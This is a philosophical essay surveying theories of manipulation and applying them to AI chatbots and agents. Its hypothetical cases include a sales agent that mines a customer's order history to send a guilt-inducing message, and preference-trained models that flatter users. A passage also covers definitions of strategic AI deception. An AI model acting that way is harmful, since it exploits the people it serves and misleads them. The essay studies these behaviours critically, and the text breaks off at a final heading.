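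This makes the account depend mostly on covertness. The diagram for the informative message has the same shape as the one for the timer, with a belief about crash tests in place of a belief about a deadline. To separate them, Carroll and colleagues have to say that customers don't understand how the timer influences their behaviour. That works for a false timer, but less well for a chatbot that openly makes a customer feel guilty, or for Janice, who could see what her father was doing. They reply to such cases that a person who is aware of the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't, but neither description fits someone who gives in to nagging.

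### What people would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, drops incentives and covertness and considers only a statement's effect on people. The motive is partly practical. A political campaign might use a language model to write individual text messages, some of them misleading, without anyone on its staff knowing or intending it. Those messages could change an election regardless of what happens inside the model.

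The standard comes from what Tarsney calls *semi-ideal conditions*. A person is in these conditions for a choice if they have been shown all the relevant publicly available information and have had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is. They needn't reason well or draw the right conclusions. Tarsney deliberately doesn't require perfect rationality, because nobody can observe a perfectly rational version of a voter, but researchers could put real people in roughly semi-ideal conditions and find out what they think.

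A statement is then deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that her car seat is unsafe, but would say 70% if she had seen the evidence. A message that moves her to 60% is not deceptive, because it brings her closer to 70%. A message that moves her to 40% is deceptive, and so is one that frightens her into believing 95%, because she is now 25 points away instead of 20.

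A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option that they would, under semi-ideal conditions, consider worse than the one they would have chosen without the statement. The standard is what they would endorse for themselves as they actually are, not what they would do if they were better informed. For instance, a well-informed person has no need to look up a seat's recall history, but could still advise her uninformed self to do so.

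Tarsney's standard is the person's own informed view, because a standard based on the truth or the good might permit a great deal of paternalism. For example, a system could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to lead people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney thinks we shouldn't approve of this, at least for the foreseeable future, because somebody would have to decide which beliefs and values the system should promote.

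This account and the functional reading can classify the same message differently. Suppose a customer's car seat has been in a collision. She doesn't plan to replace it, although she would if she had read the safety advice. The chatbot's line about parents who never forgave themselves gets her to buy a new one. If the line tends to have this result for customers like her, it isn't manipulative on Tarsney's definition, because it leads them to the choice they would endorse. On the functional reading it is manipulative, because the shop's tests selected it for increasing sales, not for showing anyone a reason. Pepp and her colleagues would also call it manipulative if it works by making people too anxious to think.

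The accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. A public health service might use a chatbot whose only function is to explain the evidence about a medicine. If its accurate list of rare side effects tends to scare patients off a treatment they would endorse after reading everything, the list counts as manipulative under Tarsney's definition. The definition does identify a serious fault in the list, but it is hard to accept that the fault is manipulation. The case resembles that of the teacher who sincerely shows a class a misleading chart.

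The functional definition seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by "manipulative". The customer with the damaged seat could be glad that she replaced it and still object to how the shop got her to do it. But Tarsney is willing to extend the word beyond ordinary usage, arguing that society should hold AI-generated content to stricter standards than it applies to people. A regulator who wants to know whether a system leaves people worse informed might reasonably prefer Tarsney's definition to one that depends on how the system was selected.

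An evaluator using it would have to compare many people's initial choices, their choices after talking to the system, and the choices they endorse after something like a full inquiry, across many topics. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and suggests training other AI systems to do much of it.

Tarsney objects to the rival definitions mostly because they attribute too much to machines. Measuring benefit by the training objective seems too narrow to Tarsney, while inferring a system's objective from its behaviour again raises the difficulty of attributing preferences to it. The "as if" in Carroll and colleagues' definition has a similar problem, because a system might consistently push people in one direction even if its behaviour doesn't fit any coherent set of incentives. Tarsney also thinks it is a mistake to focus on whether a system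 bypasses deliberation, because people often accept the word of a trustworthy source without deliberating, and may benefit from doing so.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) criticises definitions like Tarsney's from the opposite side, arguing that they include fairly simple and harmless forms of deception along with the dangerous ones, and give researchers little guidance on what to look for inside a model. Berger's topic is deception, but the same criticism applies to definitions of manipulation. Berger instead counts any state that plays the right role in guiding behaviour as a belief or desire in a thin sense. Even a thermostat has such states, though with hardly any content. A system deceives strategically if it causes a false belief, represents that belief as false, and acts as it does because it is set to produce the belief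 and represents its behaviour as a way to do so. The shop's testing tool wouldn't qualify, because it represents sales figures and nothing about what customers believe. That is a reason to distinguish the tool from a scheming system, but not a reason to deny that its timer is manipulative.

### Behaviour that results from an injustice

These definitions all concern the influence or its source. Klenk has also proposed an account of what it is to *be* manipulated, which he thinks can happen without a manipulator. On this account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago wronged Othello by lying to him, and that wrong explains why Othello believed Desdemona unfaithful and killed her. If Othello had formed the same belief because of a bad dream, his actions would have been just as terrible, but he wouldn't have been manipulated.

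An injustice can occur without an agent causing it. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, in which women in the 1970s could not adequately communicate their experiences of sexual harassment, partly because they had little social power. No particular person caused this. Klenk concludes that technology can likewise contribute to an injustice, and thereby to manipulated behaviour, without having intentions. The first 1,000 visitors who saw the shop's false timer illustrate this view well. If they were entitled not to be lied to about the price, and the lie explains why they bought, they were manipulated from the first day of the test, whatever the timer's function was then.

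The phrase "in the right way" excludes some injustices. In a case from David Enoch, kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she develops a passion for playing. The kidnapping helped to cause that passion, but she wasn't manipulated into it. Klenk's explanation is that she would also have taken up the piano in similar circumstances without the injustice, for example if she had been stuck in the same room for some innocent reason.

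This condition also helps with the reversed test. Customers who bought a seat after reading the crash-test comparison would presumably have bought it if a conscientious shop assistant had shown them the same comparison. The shop's indifference doesn't explain their decision in the right way, so they weren't manipulated, even if the shop wrongs its customers by not caring whether its messages reveal reasons.

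Klenk supports the account with an unpublished experiment he ran with Xun Liu and Jeffrey Hancock. Participants read short descriptions of standard cases of manipulation, such as Othello's, and rated whether the victim had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. They agreed that the cases were manipulation but disagreed about which of these features explained it. Klenk suggests that they were all responding to an underlying injustice. That is possible, but they didn't rate injustice, so the result could equally mean that there are several kinds of manipulation.

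The account's main weakness is that an injustice can explain what people do without being manipulation. Klenk discusses low underpasses that keep some of a city's residents from reaching a public beach, and accepts that his view counts those residents as manipulated. It would be more natural to say that the city has shut them out. They may know exactly why they can't get to the beach, and their beliefs, desires and feelings may be entirely reasonable. Robbery raises the same difficulty, since it is an injustice and explains why the victim hands over the wallet.

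## Whether the carelessness account covers too much, and how its rivals reply

Klenk's account of being manipulated has trouble excluding robberies and low underpasses. His account of *acting* manipulatively has a similar problem. It requires only that someone aims to influence another person without caring whether the means of influence reveals reasons, so it includes behaviour that most people consider harmless.

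### Selling, parenting, flirting and dressing up

Klenk acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2021, granting that his view "invites us to view very many economic interactions as manipulative". For example, a greengrocer who puts the shiniest apples at the front wants to sell apples and doesn't ask whether shine is a reason to buy one. A waiter may smile only to get bigger tips. The explanation test would cover even a shop that publishes honest price lists only to bring in customers, because the shop didn't choose them in order to reveal reasons.

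Parents do much the same when, for example, a father gets a three-year-old to put her shoes on by suggesting a race to the door. Klenk counts such parents as manipulative, but this father might be glad to explain that the pavement is cold if the child could understand, so it would be unfair to call him indifferent. The 2021 wording, "disregards", perhaps allows us to excuse him, but the explanation test does not, because he didn't choose the race even partly to reveal reasons to her.

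People who flirt hold a glance a little too long or laugh too much at a weak joke, because it makes the other person like them. Some philosophers would accept that this is manipulation. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that winning someone's love often involves a good deal of manipulation and may require it (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Dressing up for an interview is harder to accept as manipulation. An interviewer learns very little from one suit about what the candidate is like from day to day. The suit may show that he takes the job seriously, but most candidates would wear whatever made the best impression. The candidate also can't defend himself by saying that he had to wear something. Defenders of nudges, which change how people encounter a choice in order to improve what they choose, sometimes argue this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds with the example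 of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Although some bumping was inevitable, he chose that bump for its effect.

The objection is strongest when the influencer wants only to change how somebody feels. Klenk's definition includes getting people to do, think or feel something, so it covers a mother who sings her baby to sleep without wondering whether the song reveals any reason to sleep. Nobody would call her even mildly manipulative. Klenk could exempt targets who can't respond to reasons at all, but then he would need to explain why the parents of toddlers aren't at least partly exempt.

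### A neutral word

Klenk's reply relies on using "manipulation" in a morally neutral sense. The greengrocer and the father manipulate, but probably neither does anything wrong, since whether manipulation is wrong depends on the circumstances. Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which would fit Klenk's view well. Patients can expect their doctor to try to explain things to them, whereas diners can't expect that of a waiter who smiles at them.

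A neutral definition answers the charge of harshness, but it gives up the condemning sense of the word "manipulation". Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity, and displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. A lullaby does none of these things. The neutral definition also creates a problem for the common view in medical ethics that manipulation invalidates consent. If putting on a suit is manipulation, then either the employer never validly agreed to hire the candidate or manipulation often leaves consent intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a neutral definition only moves the problem, since we still want to know what separates wrongful manipulation from harmless manipulation.

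Klenk himself also relies on the condemning sense. He argues against the hidden-influence view partly by pointing out that Allen Wood finds it appalling when advertisers manipulate people without deceiving them. And in Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk objects to definitions that only list features, partly because people seem to have a fairly uniform moral response to manipulation, which a list wouldn't explain. But nobody responds to a lullaby as they do to gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). So either the carelessness account covers too much, or the moral response isn't uniform and Klenk loses one of his arguments against lists.

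The loss would matter less if Sophie Gibert is right. She argued in 2023 that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, so the label "manipulation" adds nothing to the criticism. But she then has to find such a right in every clearly wrongful case. It isn't obvious which right Janice's father infringes when he says her parents will be sick with fear, unless it is a right not to be manipulated.

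Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, thinks the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default, and points out that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. Manipulation could be wrong by default and still be acceptable in such cases, because special rules can permit it, as the rules of poker do. But this doesn't help the carelessness account, because a mother can acceptably sing to her baby without any special rules.

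### When an honest explanation manipulates

Wang, Klenk and Franke applied these ideas to algorithmic transparency, the disclosure of how an automated system reaches its decisions. In *Transparency as Manipulation?*, Wang (2022) argued that such disclosure can be a means of control. Wang drew on Michel Foucault's idea of disciplinary power, which works by getting people to regulate themselves. For example, people who learn which habits raise a credit score may start living by them without asking whether the score deserves that authority. Wang understood manipulation as the intentional exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.

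Franke replied that even if transparency is manipulation, it doesn't follow that it is good or bad, and that people may have good reasons to evaluate it differently. In *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* (2023), Wang agreed with part of this but insisted that society has a moral duty to care. Wang also said that such manipulation need not be the kind Foucault described. The two positions are closer than they look, because we can have a duty to look into a practice before we know whether it is wrong.

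Klenk agreed with Wang's conclusion but not with the appeal to vulnerability. A bank might explain its credit-scoring system to satisfy regulators and gain customers' trust. If it didn't design the explanation to show customers why the system deserves trust, the explanation is manipulative on Klenk's view, even if every word is true. His account is broad enough to cover this case even if customers learn exactly what they need to know.

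In 2024, Franke raised a political worry about asking influencers to improve people's decisions by revealing reasons. Franke thought this comes indirectly close to the ideal of positive liberty, which Isaiah Berlin distinguished from negative liberty, or freedom from external constraints. Positive liberty is living as one's "higher self" would, and authorities can abuse this ideal by claiming to know people's true interests better than the people themselves do.

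Klenk answered that his view is closer to negative liberty, because revealing reasons means giving people good information. Telling someone that an algorithm determines her credit rating is accurate, but it is useless if she doesn't know what a credit rating is. He also argued that his view concerns how people form their attitudes, not which attitudes they should have. Since manipulation may be permissible, anyone who wants to restrict manipulative transparency needs a further moral argument.

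That last reply largely concedes Franke's point against Wang, that calling transparency manipulative doesn't establish whether it is bad. Klenk's claim about negative liberty is less convincing. If the bank's explanation is excellent, customers have all the information they need for either kind of liberty, but the indifference view still counts the bank as manipulative if it was thinking only of regulators. So the view doesn't really measure anyone's liberty. Wang's contribution doesn't depend on either dispute, since accurate disclosure can influence people in ways that its accuracy doesn't justify.

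### Giving in as a mistake

Intention theorists have a simpler explanation of why lullabies and honest price lists aren't manipulative: nobody is trying to make anything go wrong in anyone's mind. But they lacked a good treatment of pressure. Noggle proposed one in 2020 and defended it at length in his 2025 book, *Manipulation*. According to his Mistake Account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief or an unfitting emotion, as in his 1996 trickery account, but it can also be an *akratic* choice, one that a person makes against their own judgement about what is best. Suppose a teenager nags for a new phone until her father, who still thinks it a bad idea, gives in and buys it. He has no false beliefs about the phone, but buying it was a mistake by his own judgement.

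This account improves on the trickery account. It fits Sarah, who judges that she shouldn't drink but accepts Percy's drinks anyway. It also excludes the lullaby and the race to the door, since neither the baby nor the toddler makes a mistake. But it may not exclude the suit, so Klenk's account is not the only one that has trouble with interviews. A candidate who hopes the interviewer will pay more attention to his clothes than they deserve is hoping for a fault of attention, so he still counts as a mild manipulator.

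On the Mistake Account, whether pressure manipulates people depends on how they give in. Suppose a second father decides, after an hour of nagging, that peace and quiet is worth buying a phone for. He acts on his judgement, so he isn't weak-willed, and the account implies that the nagging didn't manipulate him. Noggle could say that his daughter still *tried* to manipulate him, if she was hoping to wear him down. But a child who nags may not care whether her father gives in against his judgement or decides that giving in is best, as long as she gets the phone. Carola makes no mistake either if she thinks that, given Mark's threat, eating his lunch is the best thing to do. Shlomo Cohen, among others, doubts that pressure always works through weakness of will.

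Whether the Mistake Account counts careless influence as manipulative depends on its wording. In 2020, Noggle described manipulation as the *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake. His Stanford Encyclopedia article summarises the later theory as one about influence that *operates* by inducing a mistake. Nobody at the shop tried to make the woman with the car seat feel excessive guilt, but the chatbot's message may well have worked by making her feel it. The later wording therefore lets the account count the message as manipulative, but only because it no longer mentions the influencer's intention.

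The same choice arises with fake news. Klenk argues that people who share it are usually more like manipulators than deceivers, because they don't particularly want anyone to believe something false but aren't concerned with communicating the truth either. They aren't manipulating if manipulation is an attempt to induce a mistake. If manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake, they are manipulating unless the story happens to be true. On Klenk's account, whether the story is true makes no difference.

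On either wording, the Mistake Account still implies that a politician who argues soundly for a cause she doesn't care about is not manipulative, but Noggle can reasonably reply that she is merely insincere. A voter who found out would probably be quicker to call her a hypocrite than a manipulator.

Noggle also uses mistakes to explain why manipulation is bad. Cohen questions whether mistakes are bad in the right way, and people do often feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, but most of their mistakes don't make them feel that way. Noggle and Cohen discuss each other's theories in a set of four papers. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies scheduled the papers for September 2026 and commentaries by other authors for March 2027.

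### Interfering with the response to reasons

Massimo Renzo, a philosopher at King's College London, still holds that manipulation requires intention. According to NUS Law's *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, he began with an account of how autonomous people ideally make decisions and treated manipulation as a distinctive interference with that process. In a 2025 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, he writes that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, aiming to make them either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

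The manipulator exploits the target's ability to reason rather than bypassing it. Iago needs Othello to draw conclusions, and gets him to draw the wrong ones. Renzo thinks this explains why manipulation is wrong, since it turns people's agency against them and uses it for someone else's ends. He extends the explanation to benevolent manipulators, who impose an end on someone even when that end is the person's own success.

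The clause about wrong reasons gives Renzo a better answer to the school cafeteria case than the trickery account had. The children have good reason to eat salad, but if the manager intends them to take it because it is at eye level, he intends them to do the right thing for a poor reason. But a job candidate who hopes his suit will get him hired intends much the same thing, even if he is the best candidate. Renzo could say that neither the manager nor the candidate interferes with an effort to respond to reasons. That is plausible when a child takes whatever is nearest, but less so when an interviewer is trying to choose well.

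Renzo's account fits the car-seat case badly. The shop's staff wanted sales, and none of them intended to interfere with the customer's thinking. People don't usually intend every unknown consequence of a method they adopt, so it would be hard to say that the staff intended whatever the winning message did. Mark's threat is also difficult for the account, because once he has made it, Carola has a reason to eat the lunch and responds to it properly. To count Mark as manipulative, Renzo would have to say that the relevant reasons are the ones she had before the threat.

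A four-year-old who makes herself cry to get an ice cream seems to be manipulating her parents, but she probably has no concept of their "reasons" and so can't intend to interfere with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this as a difficulty for theories that require complicated intentions, and adds that some people manipulate out of habit. The carelessness account handles both cases more easily because it requires only that the manipulator has an aim and lacks a certain concern, but this weak requirement also makes it count the lullaby as manipulation.

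### Doing without a strict definition

Cohen's 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will work. Cohen treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, so that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the standard examples. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor he calls "mechanification", in which the influencer operates a person as one might operate a machine. The metaphor fits better the more an influence has certain features, such as

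- an intention to influence the target in a mechanical way
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- effects that the target doesn't want
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

The last of these explains much about the harmless cases. Everyone expects candidates to dress up, and interviewers can allow for it. Suppose a candidate found out which perfume the interviewer's late mother had worn, and wore it to the interview. He would still be using how he presents himself to make a good impression, but the perfume would be far more manipulative than the suit. Klenk's definition puts both in the same category and leaves ethics to explain the difference.

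Klenk's complaint that lists have nothing to unify them is weaker against Cohen, because the metaphor gives Cohen's list some unity. But Cohen still needs to give designers some guidance on how to weigh the six features against each other, since, as Klenk points out, making an influence more transparent may also make it more harmful. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein also holds that there is no single definition, and uses a rough one that, like the account Klenk criticised, is based on people's capacity for reflection. Sunstein wants a legal right against manipulation, and a definition for that purpose only has to pick out the forms that governments should regulate.

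The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests another way to limit Klenk's account, by combining the careless attitude with a more specific description of the influence it leads to. The entry doesn't work out the details, but one version would say that an influencer acts manipulatively if they aim to influence someone, disregard whether the means reveals reasons, and use a means that tends to work by inducing a mistake. The lullaby, the honest price list and the bank's excellent explanation of its credit scores would then no longer count as manipulative. The car-seat message would still count if it tends to make parents feel more guilt than they should, even though nobody intended that.

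The hybrid includes the words "tends to" because a manipulator may fail, and requiring an actual mistake would repeat the fault that Klenk found in the hidden-influence view. Klenk still has reason to object to the hybrid, because it excludes the politician with the sound arguments, and also Mark, unless Carola's decision to eat the lunch involves some mistake.

### Whose reasons count

All of these accounts need a standard for what counts as a reason or a mistake, and Anne Barnhill has suggested that ordinary usage isn't consistent about which standard applies. It could be the target's own outlook or an objective standard. Klenk left that choice open when Kelly appealed to Bart's belief about donkeys, and it also matters in ordinary selling. Suppose a shop assistant is selling a bracelet to a customer who believes that magnets cure arthritis. The assistant thinks this is nonsense, but he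 truthfully tells her that this bracelet has the strongest magnets in the shop.

The objective standard is better here, since the assistant is using the customer's belief to sway her. A standard based on the target's own outlook would also excuse a demagogue who tells a prejudiced crowd what it regards as a reason. But Klenk's definition concerns what the influencer cares about, so even under an objective standard, not everyone who offers bad reasons is a manipulator. An assistant who believes in magnets himself is trying to show the customer a real reason, but is mistaken. The same is true of a sincere racist who wants his listeners to understand why they should be afraid. Klenk's account shares this result with Noggle's 1996 account, which critics faulted for it.

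Klenk also has to decide whether reasons *against* doing what the influencer wants count. His 2021 definition mentions only reasons for doing it. An estate agent may sincerely want a buyer to appreciate the garden but never mention the damp. Under this definition, what he says about the garden isn't manipulative. Klenk could treat the agent's silence as a separate means of influence, and a manipulative one, because the agent didn't choose it to reveal anything. But most sellers keep quiet about some drawback, so this would make the account even broader.

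When nobody has thought about the target's reasons, as at the car-seat shop, we can't use the influencer's sincerity to decide whether the customer's guilt was excessive. Someone else has to judge, and may judge badly. Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who describe many ordinary sales practices as manipulative, of inferring manipulation from purchases they considered foolish. She also accused them of showing contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. A standard like Tarsney's, based on what customers would endorse if they had the relevant information, reduces the risk of such misjudgments. It works well for the bracelet if the customer would give up her belief in magnets after reading the evidence. If she would read everything and still believe in them, the sceptical assistant has led her to a choice she endorses, and we can object only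 to his attitude.

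## Whether a language model can itself be careless about reasons

The sceptical assistant who sells the magnetic bracelet has an attitude that is open to criticism, but a chatbot that sent the customer the same words might have no attitude at all. On Klenk's account, manipulation requires an aim to influence, a choice of means, and disregard for whether the means reveals reasons. Each condition can be read mentally, as a claim about what the influencer has in mind, or functionally, as a claim about what explains its behaviour. A language model can meet a condition on one reading and fail it on the other. Whether it meets a condition depends largely on how a developer trained it and what an operator has told it to do.

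### A text predictor, a chatbot and a sales agent

A model trained only to predict text might continue a story about a saleswoman and a hesitant mother by having the saleswoman mention parents who never forgave themselves. During training, the developer compared the model's predictions with existing text, and people's reactions to its output played no part. The model therefore has no aim to influence the reader, on either reading. Salespeople use such lines because they work, which is partly why the lines appear in the training text. But the model would have learned an ineffective line just as readily if people had written it as often.

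Without an aim, the model can't choose a means to it either. It does lack any concern for reasons, but so does the photocopier.

Preference training changes this, because readers' reactions now help to explain which answers the model gives. On the functional reading, the model aims to influence readers so that they think well of its answers. Its means include clear explanation, a reassuring tone and flattery. Whether it disregards reasons depends on what the raters rewarded. Revealing reasons is part of why the model writes as it does if raters preferred an account of a drug because it helped them understand the drug, but not if they preferred hearing that their business plan was brilliant. On the mental reading, the model would have to want approval, and the ratings alone don't establish that it wants anything.

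Preference training by itself may give a model the aim of pleasing or convincing people without a salesman's further aim of selling them something. This is because the raters aren't customers: someone who approves of advice about car seats isn't buying a car seat.

The operator can supply the rest. Suppose a shop sets up an agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps without supervision, and tells it to sell a particular customer a car seat. The agent sends her a comparison of crash tests and gets no reply. It then finds in her order history that she recently bought a present for a two-year-old, and sends her a message about how quickly accidents happen. The agent has an aim on the functional reading. It also meets Carroll and colleagues' behavioural test for intent, since it changes its message when the first one fails. It comes closer than the chatbot to choosing a means, because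 it tried one approach and then switched to another.

The only condition still in question is disregard for reasons. The shop's instruction doesn't mention reasons, but the agent's behavior also depends on its training. Its developer might have trained it to drop any message that is irrelevant to the customer's decision. If so, it would have looked for a better reason when the crash tests failed, or given up.

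### No care, so no carelessness

Many people would say that only something capable of care can be careless. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues along these lines that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent needs mental states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet thinks language models are like a thermometer, whose reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person is who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one.

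The title refers to how a model produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a simplified example with invented figures, a model might give a 60% chance to a message about the age of the customer's seat and a 40% chance to one about guilt. Over many runs, about four customers in ten would receive the guilt message. Keshet points out that randomness only makes the output less predictable and doesn't make the model its author, even though the model may look as if it sometimes decides to be decent. Keshet says much the same about "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers. They select an answer for its likelihood, its consistency with other candidates or its score, but in Keshet's view they don't recognise anything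 as a reason.

Keshet is right about randomness, but this doesn't settle whether the guilt message is manipulative. A salesman who tosses a coin to decide between two guilt trips is still manipulative, because he chose both options for their effect. Similarly, the random draw explains why one customer got the guilt message and another didn't, but the training explains why that message had a 40% chance of being drawn.

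Keshet's description of training fits the text predictor better than the other two systems. According to Keshet, models learn statistical regularities in language, and sampling happens only after training. In the usual form of preference training, however, the model samples its own answers and the developer adjusts it according to how those answers score, so statistical regularities in existing text no longer fully explain what the model produces.

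Keshet could accept this and still insist that the model's states mean nothing *to the model*, however it came to have them. This claim relies on older arguments by the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who held that shuffling symbols according to rules isn't enough for understanding. Functionalists, who think mental states consist in their causal roles, disagree. Keshet replies that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But most functionalists would agree, because they think it also matters how the system's internal states affect one another.

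In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) takes a functionalist approach, arguing that moral agency doesn't require consciousness and that AI systems could have it in principle. But Semler doubts that existing systems qualify, because they didn't respond to moral reasons and lacked mental states on both of the theories Semler considers. One theory holds that having a belief depends on how well others can interpret you as having it, and the other that it requires a suitable inner representation. Unlike Keshet's argument, Semler's leaves room for later systems to qualify. Semler completed the thesis in January 2025, before companies widely used models as agents on long tasks, so its conclusion about existing systems needs checking again.

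Semler also distinguishes being able to act wrongly from being responsible for one's actions. Being manipulative may require neither. A four-year-old who makes herself cry to get an ice cream is manipulating her parents, though few people would hold her fully responsible. So one could accept Keshet's whole argument about responsibility and still call a chatbot manipulative in Klenk's neutral sense.

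*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* makes a blunter objection, that calling something indifferent is a category mistake if it isn't an agent. This is plausible if "indifferent" describes a failing of character. But the word can also mean just that something makes no difference to how a thing behaves. Elliott Sober's toy, which sorts balls by size, is indifferent to their colour in this sense, because colour doesn't affect which balls get through. The functional reading needs only this second sense, which doesn't imply that the toy or the chatbot has done anything wrong.

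### Careless whatever it does

The same inability to care can lead to the opposite conclusion. Klenk suggested near the end of his 2021 article that there might be "a principled obstacle" to machines influencing people without manipulating them. He wrote that most AI systems couldn't even understand causality, let alone the more complex relation between a reason and what it is a reason for. If a machine can't grasp that relation, it seems unable to aim at revealing reasons, so all its influence would be careless.

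By 2024, Klenk saw a risk that his account would count every generative AI system as necessarily manipulative, in which case it couldn't separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. He gives the example of a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells them they should be ashamed of ordering a meal. If every system were manipulative, an assistant that explained the meal's effect on the user's blood sugar would be equally manipulative, and designers would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

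The argument for this conclusion also seems to use "aim" in two senses, and neither sense, used consistently, makes every machine careless. On this argument, a machine aims to influence people because it functions to do so, but it can't aim to reveal reasons because it doesn't understand them. If aiming only requires having a function, a machine may well aim to reveal reasons, as a smoke alarm does. If aiming requires a mental state, a machine that can't have aims doesn't aim to influence anyone, so it isn't manipulative at all.

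The best defence is that some aims require more understanding than others. A system can be set up to increase sales by counting purchases, but there is no equally simple way to count the reasons it has revealed. The designers of the smoke alarm knew in advance which reason it would reveal, but a chatbot's designers cannot know this, because the chatbot has to pick out what matters to a customer whose circumstances they never considered.

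This shows that revealing reasons is harder than selling, but not that a machine cannot do it. Klenk's remark about causality relied on a book from 2018. Language models can now write correct proofs and find the faulty step in someone else's. To do this, they have to distinguish considerations that support a conclusion from those that only appear to. It is hard to deny that they can make this distinction, even if one denies that they understand what they are doing.

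Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a parallel argument about truth in their 2024 article "ChatGPT Is Bullshit". They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which the three take to be aimed at producing convincing, human-like text. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, defines "soft" bullshit as anything produced without regard for the truth, and "hard" bullshit as the kind that also involves trying to deceive people about what one is doing. Language models produce soft bullshit if they can't care about truth, and might produce hard bullshit if they have minds.

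The first half of the dilemma would also apply to a rock, which doesn't intend to convey truths either. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of claims. That is a good reason to worry about ChatGPT and not about rocks, but a difference in output doesn't give ChatGPT an attitude that the rock lacks. Some critics instead ask whether a system checks its factual answers before giving them. By that test, a chatbot that consults a list of recalled car seats before answering isn't bullshitting, even if it cares about nothing.

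The other half leaves out what preference training can select for. As Klenk notes, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that fine-tuning GPT-3 with people's ratings made its answers more truthful. If raters mark down answers they know to be false, truth helps to explain which kinds of answer the model gives. The model will still make things up, because raters will miss some falsehoods and may reward a confident guess, but its answers would then have an unreliable connection with the truth rather than none.

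Bullshit and manipulation are also easier to separate in machines than in people. If the text predictor's factual-sounding sentences are soft bullshit, they are bullshit that isn't aimed at influencing anyone, although Klenk regards bullshit as a kind of manipulation. The sales agent could manipulate without bullshitting. A developer might train it never to state a falsehood, and it could still search for the true statement that would upset a customer most.

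Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on Jürgen Habermas to reach a position close to the "always careless" one. Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they use whatever means serve their ends. People who are trying to reach an understanding implicitly claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and others can ask them to defend it. Monti argues that a chatbot can't properly make these claims because it has no experience of the world, no social relations with its users as a peer, and no inner states to be sincere about. Monti concludes that it influences people for ends other than cooperatively reaching an understanding.

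But revealing reasons requires less than Habermas's communicative action does. A bus timetable involves no sincere claims, yet its purpose is to show passengers when they have reason to leave home. Readers can evaluate a consideration on its merits even if whatever produced it had no stake in the matter. Monti accepts that a chatbot would come closer to reciprocity if it could show the sources for its statements, though it still wouldn't share a life with its users. Monti identifies a real difference between talking to a chatbot and talking to a friend, but that difference doesn't distinguish a chatbot that shames its user from one that explains.

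### Absent concern and insufficient concern

Baron's account, on which manipulators have *insufficient* concern for the other person as an agent, gives further support to the "always careless" position only if chatbots owe people concern. A chatbot has no concern for anyone, but Pepp and her colleagues point out in a note to *Manipulative Machines* that an absence of concern is insufficient only if some concern was owed. A parking meter, for example, has no concern for drivers, but it doesn't have too little, because it doesn't owe them any.

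Their point helps to distinguish faults that are easily confused in chatbots. Suppose a shop builds a chatbot to help customers compare car seats, and trains it on whether customers can explain the differences afterwards. If its database is out of date, it may recommend a seat that the manufacturer has recalled. Its advice then fails to *track* the customer's reasons, but it isn't careless in Klenk's sense, because the shop designed the comparison to reveal those reasons.

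A shop's chatbot trained only to make sales is *indifferent* to reasons, even if its database has no errors. What customers have reason to do affects its choice of messages only when giving them a good reason happens to increase sales. Calling the chatbot indifferent doesn't imply that it had a duty to anyone.

*Negligence* implies a standard. If a hospital offers patients a chatbot that explains treatments, and nobody has tested whether patients understand the explanations, somebody has taken too little care. The chatbot itself may be inadequate without being negligent, just as a lock can be too weak for a front door without having neglected a duty to the household. It may fall short of what patients can expect from a medical adviser, while the duty to meet that expectation belongs to the hospital or the developer.

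Baron's account therefore applies to a model only if the model can owe people concern, which Keshet would deny. The indifference view has no such requirement, but without a further argument about duties, it doesn't show that an indifferent model has wronged anyone.

### What the training selected for

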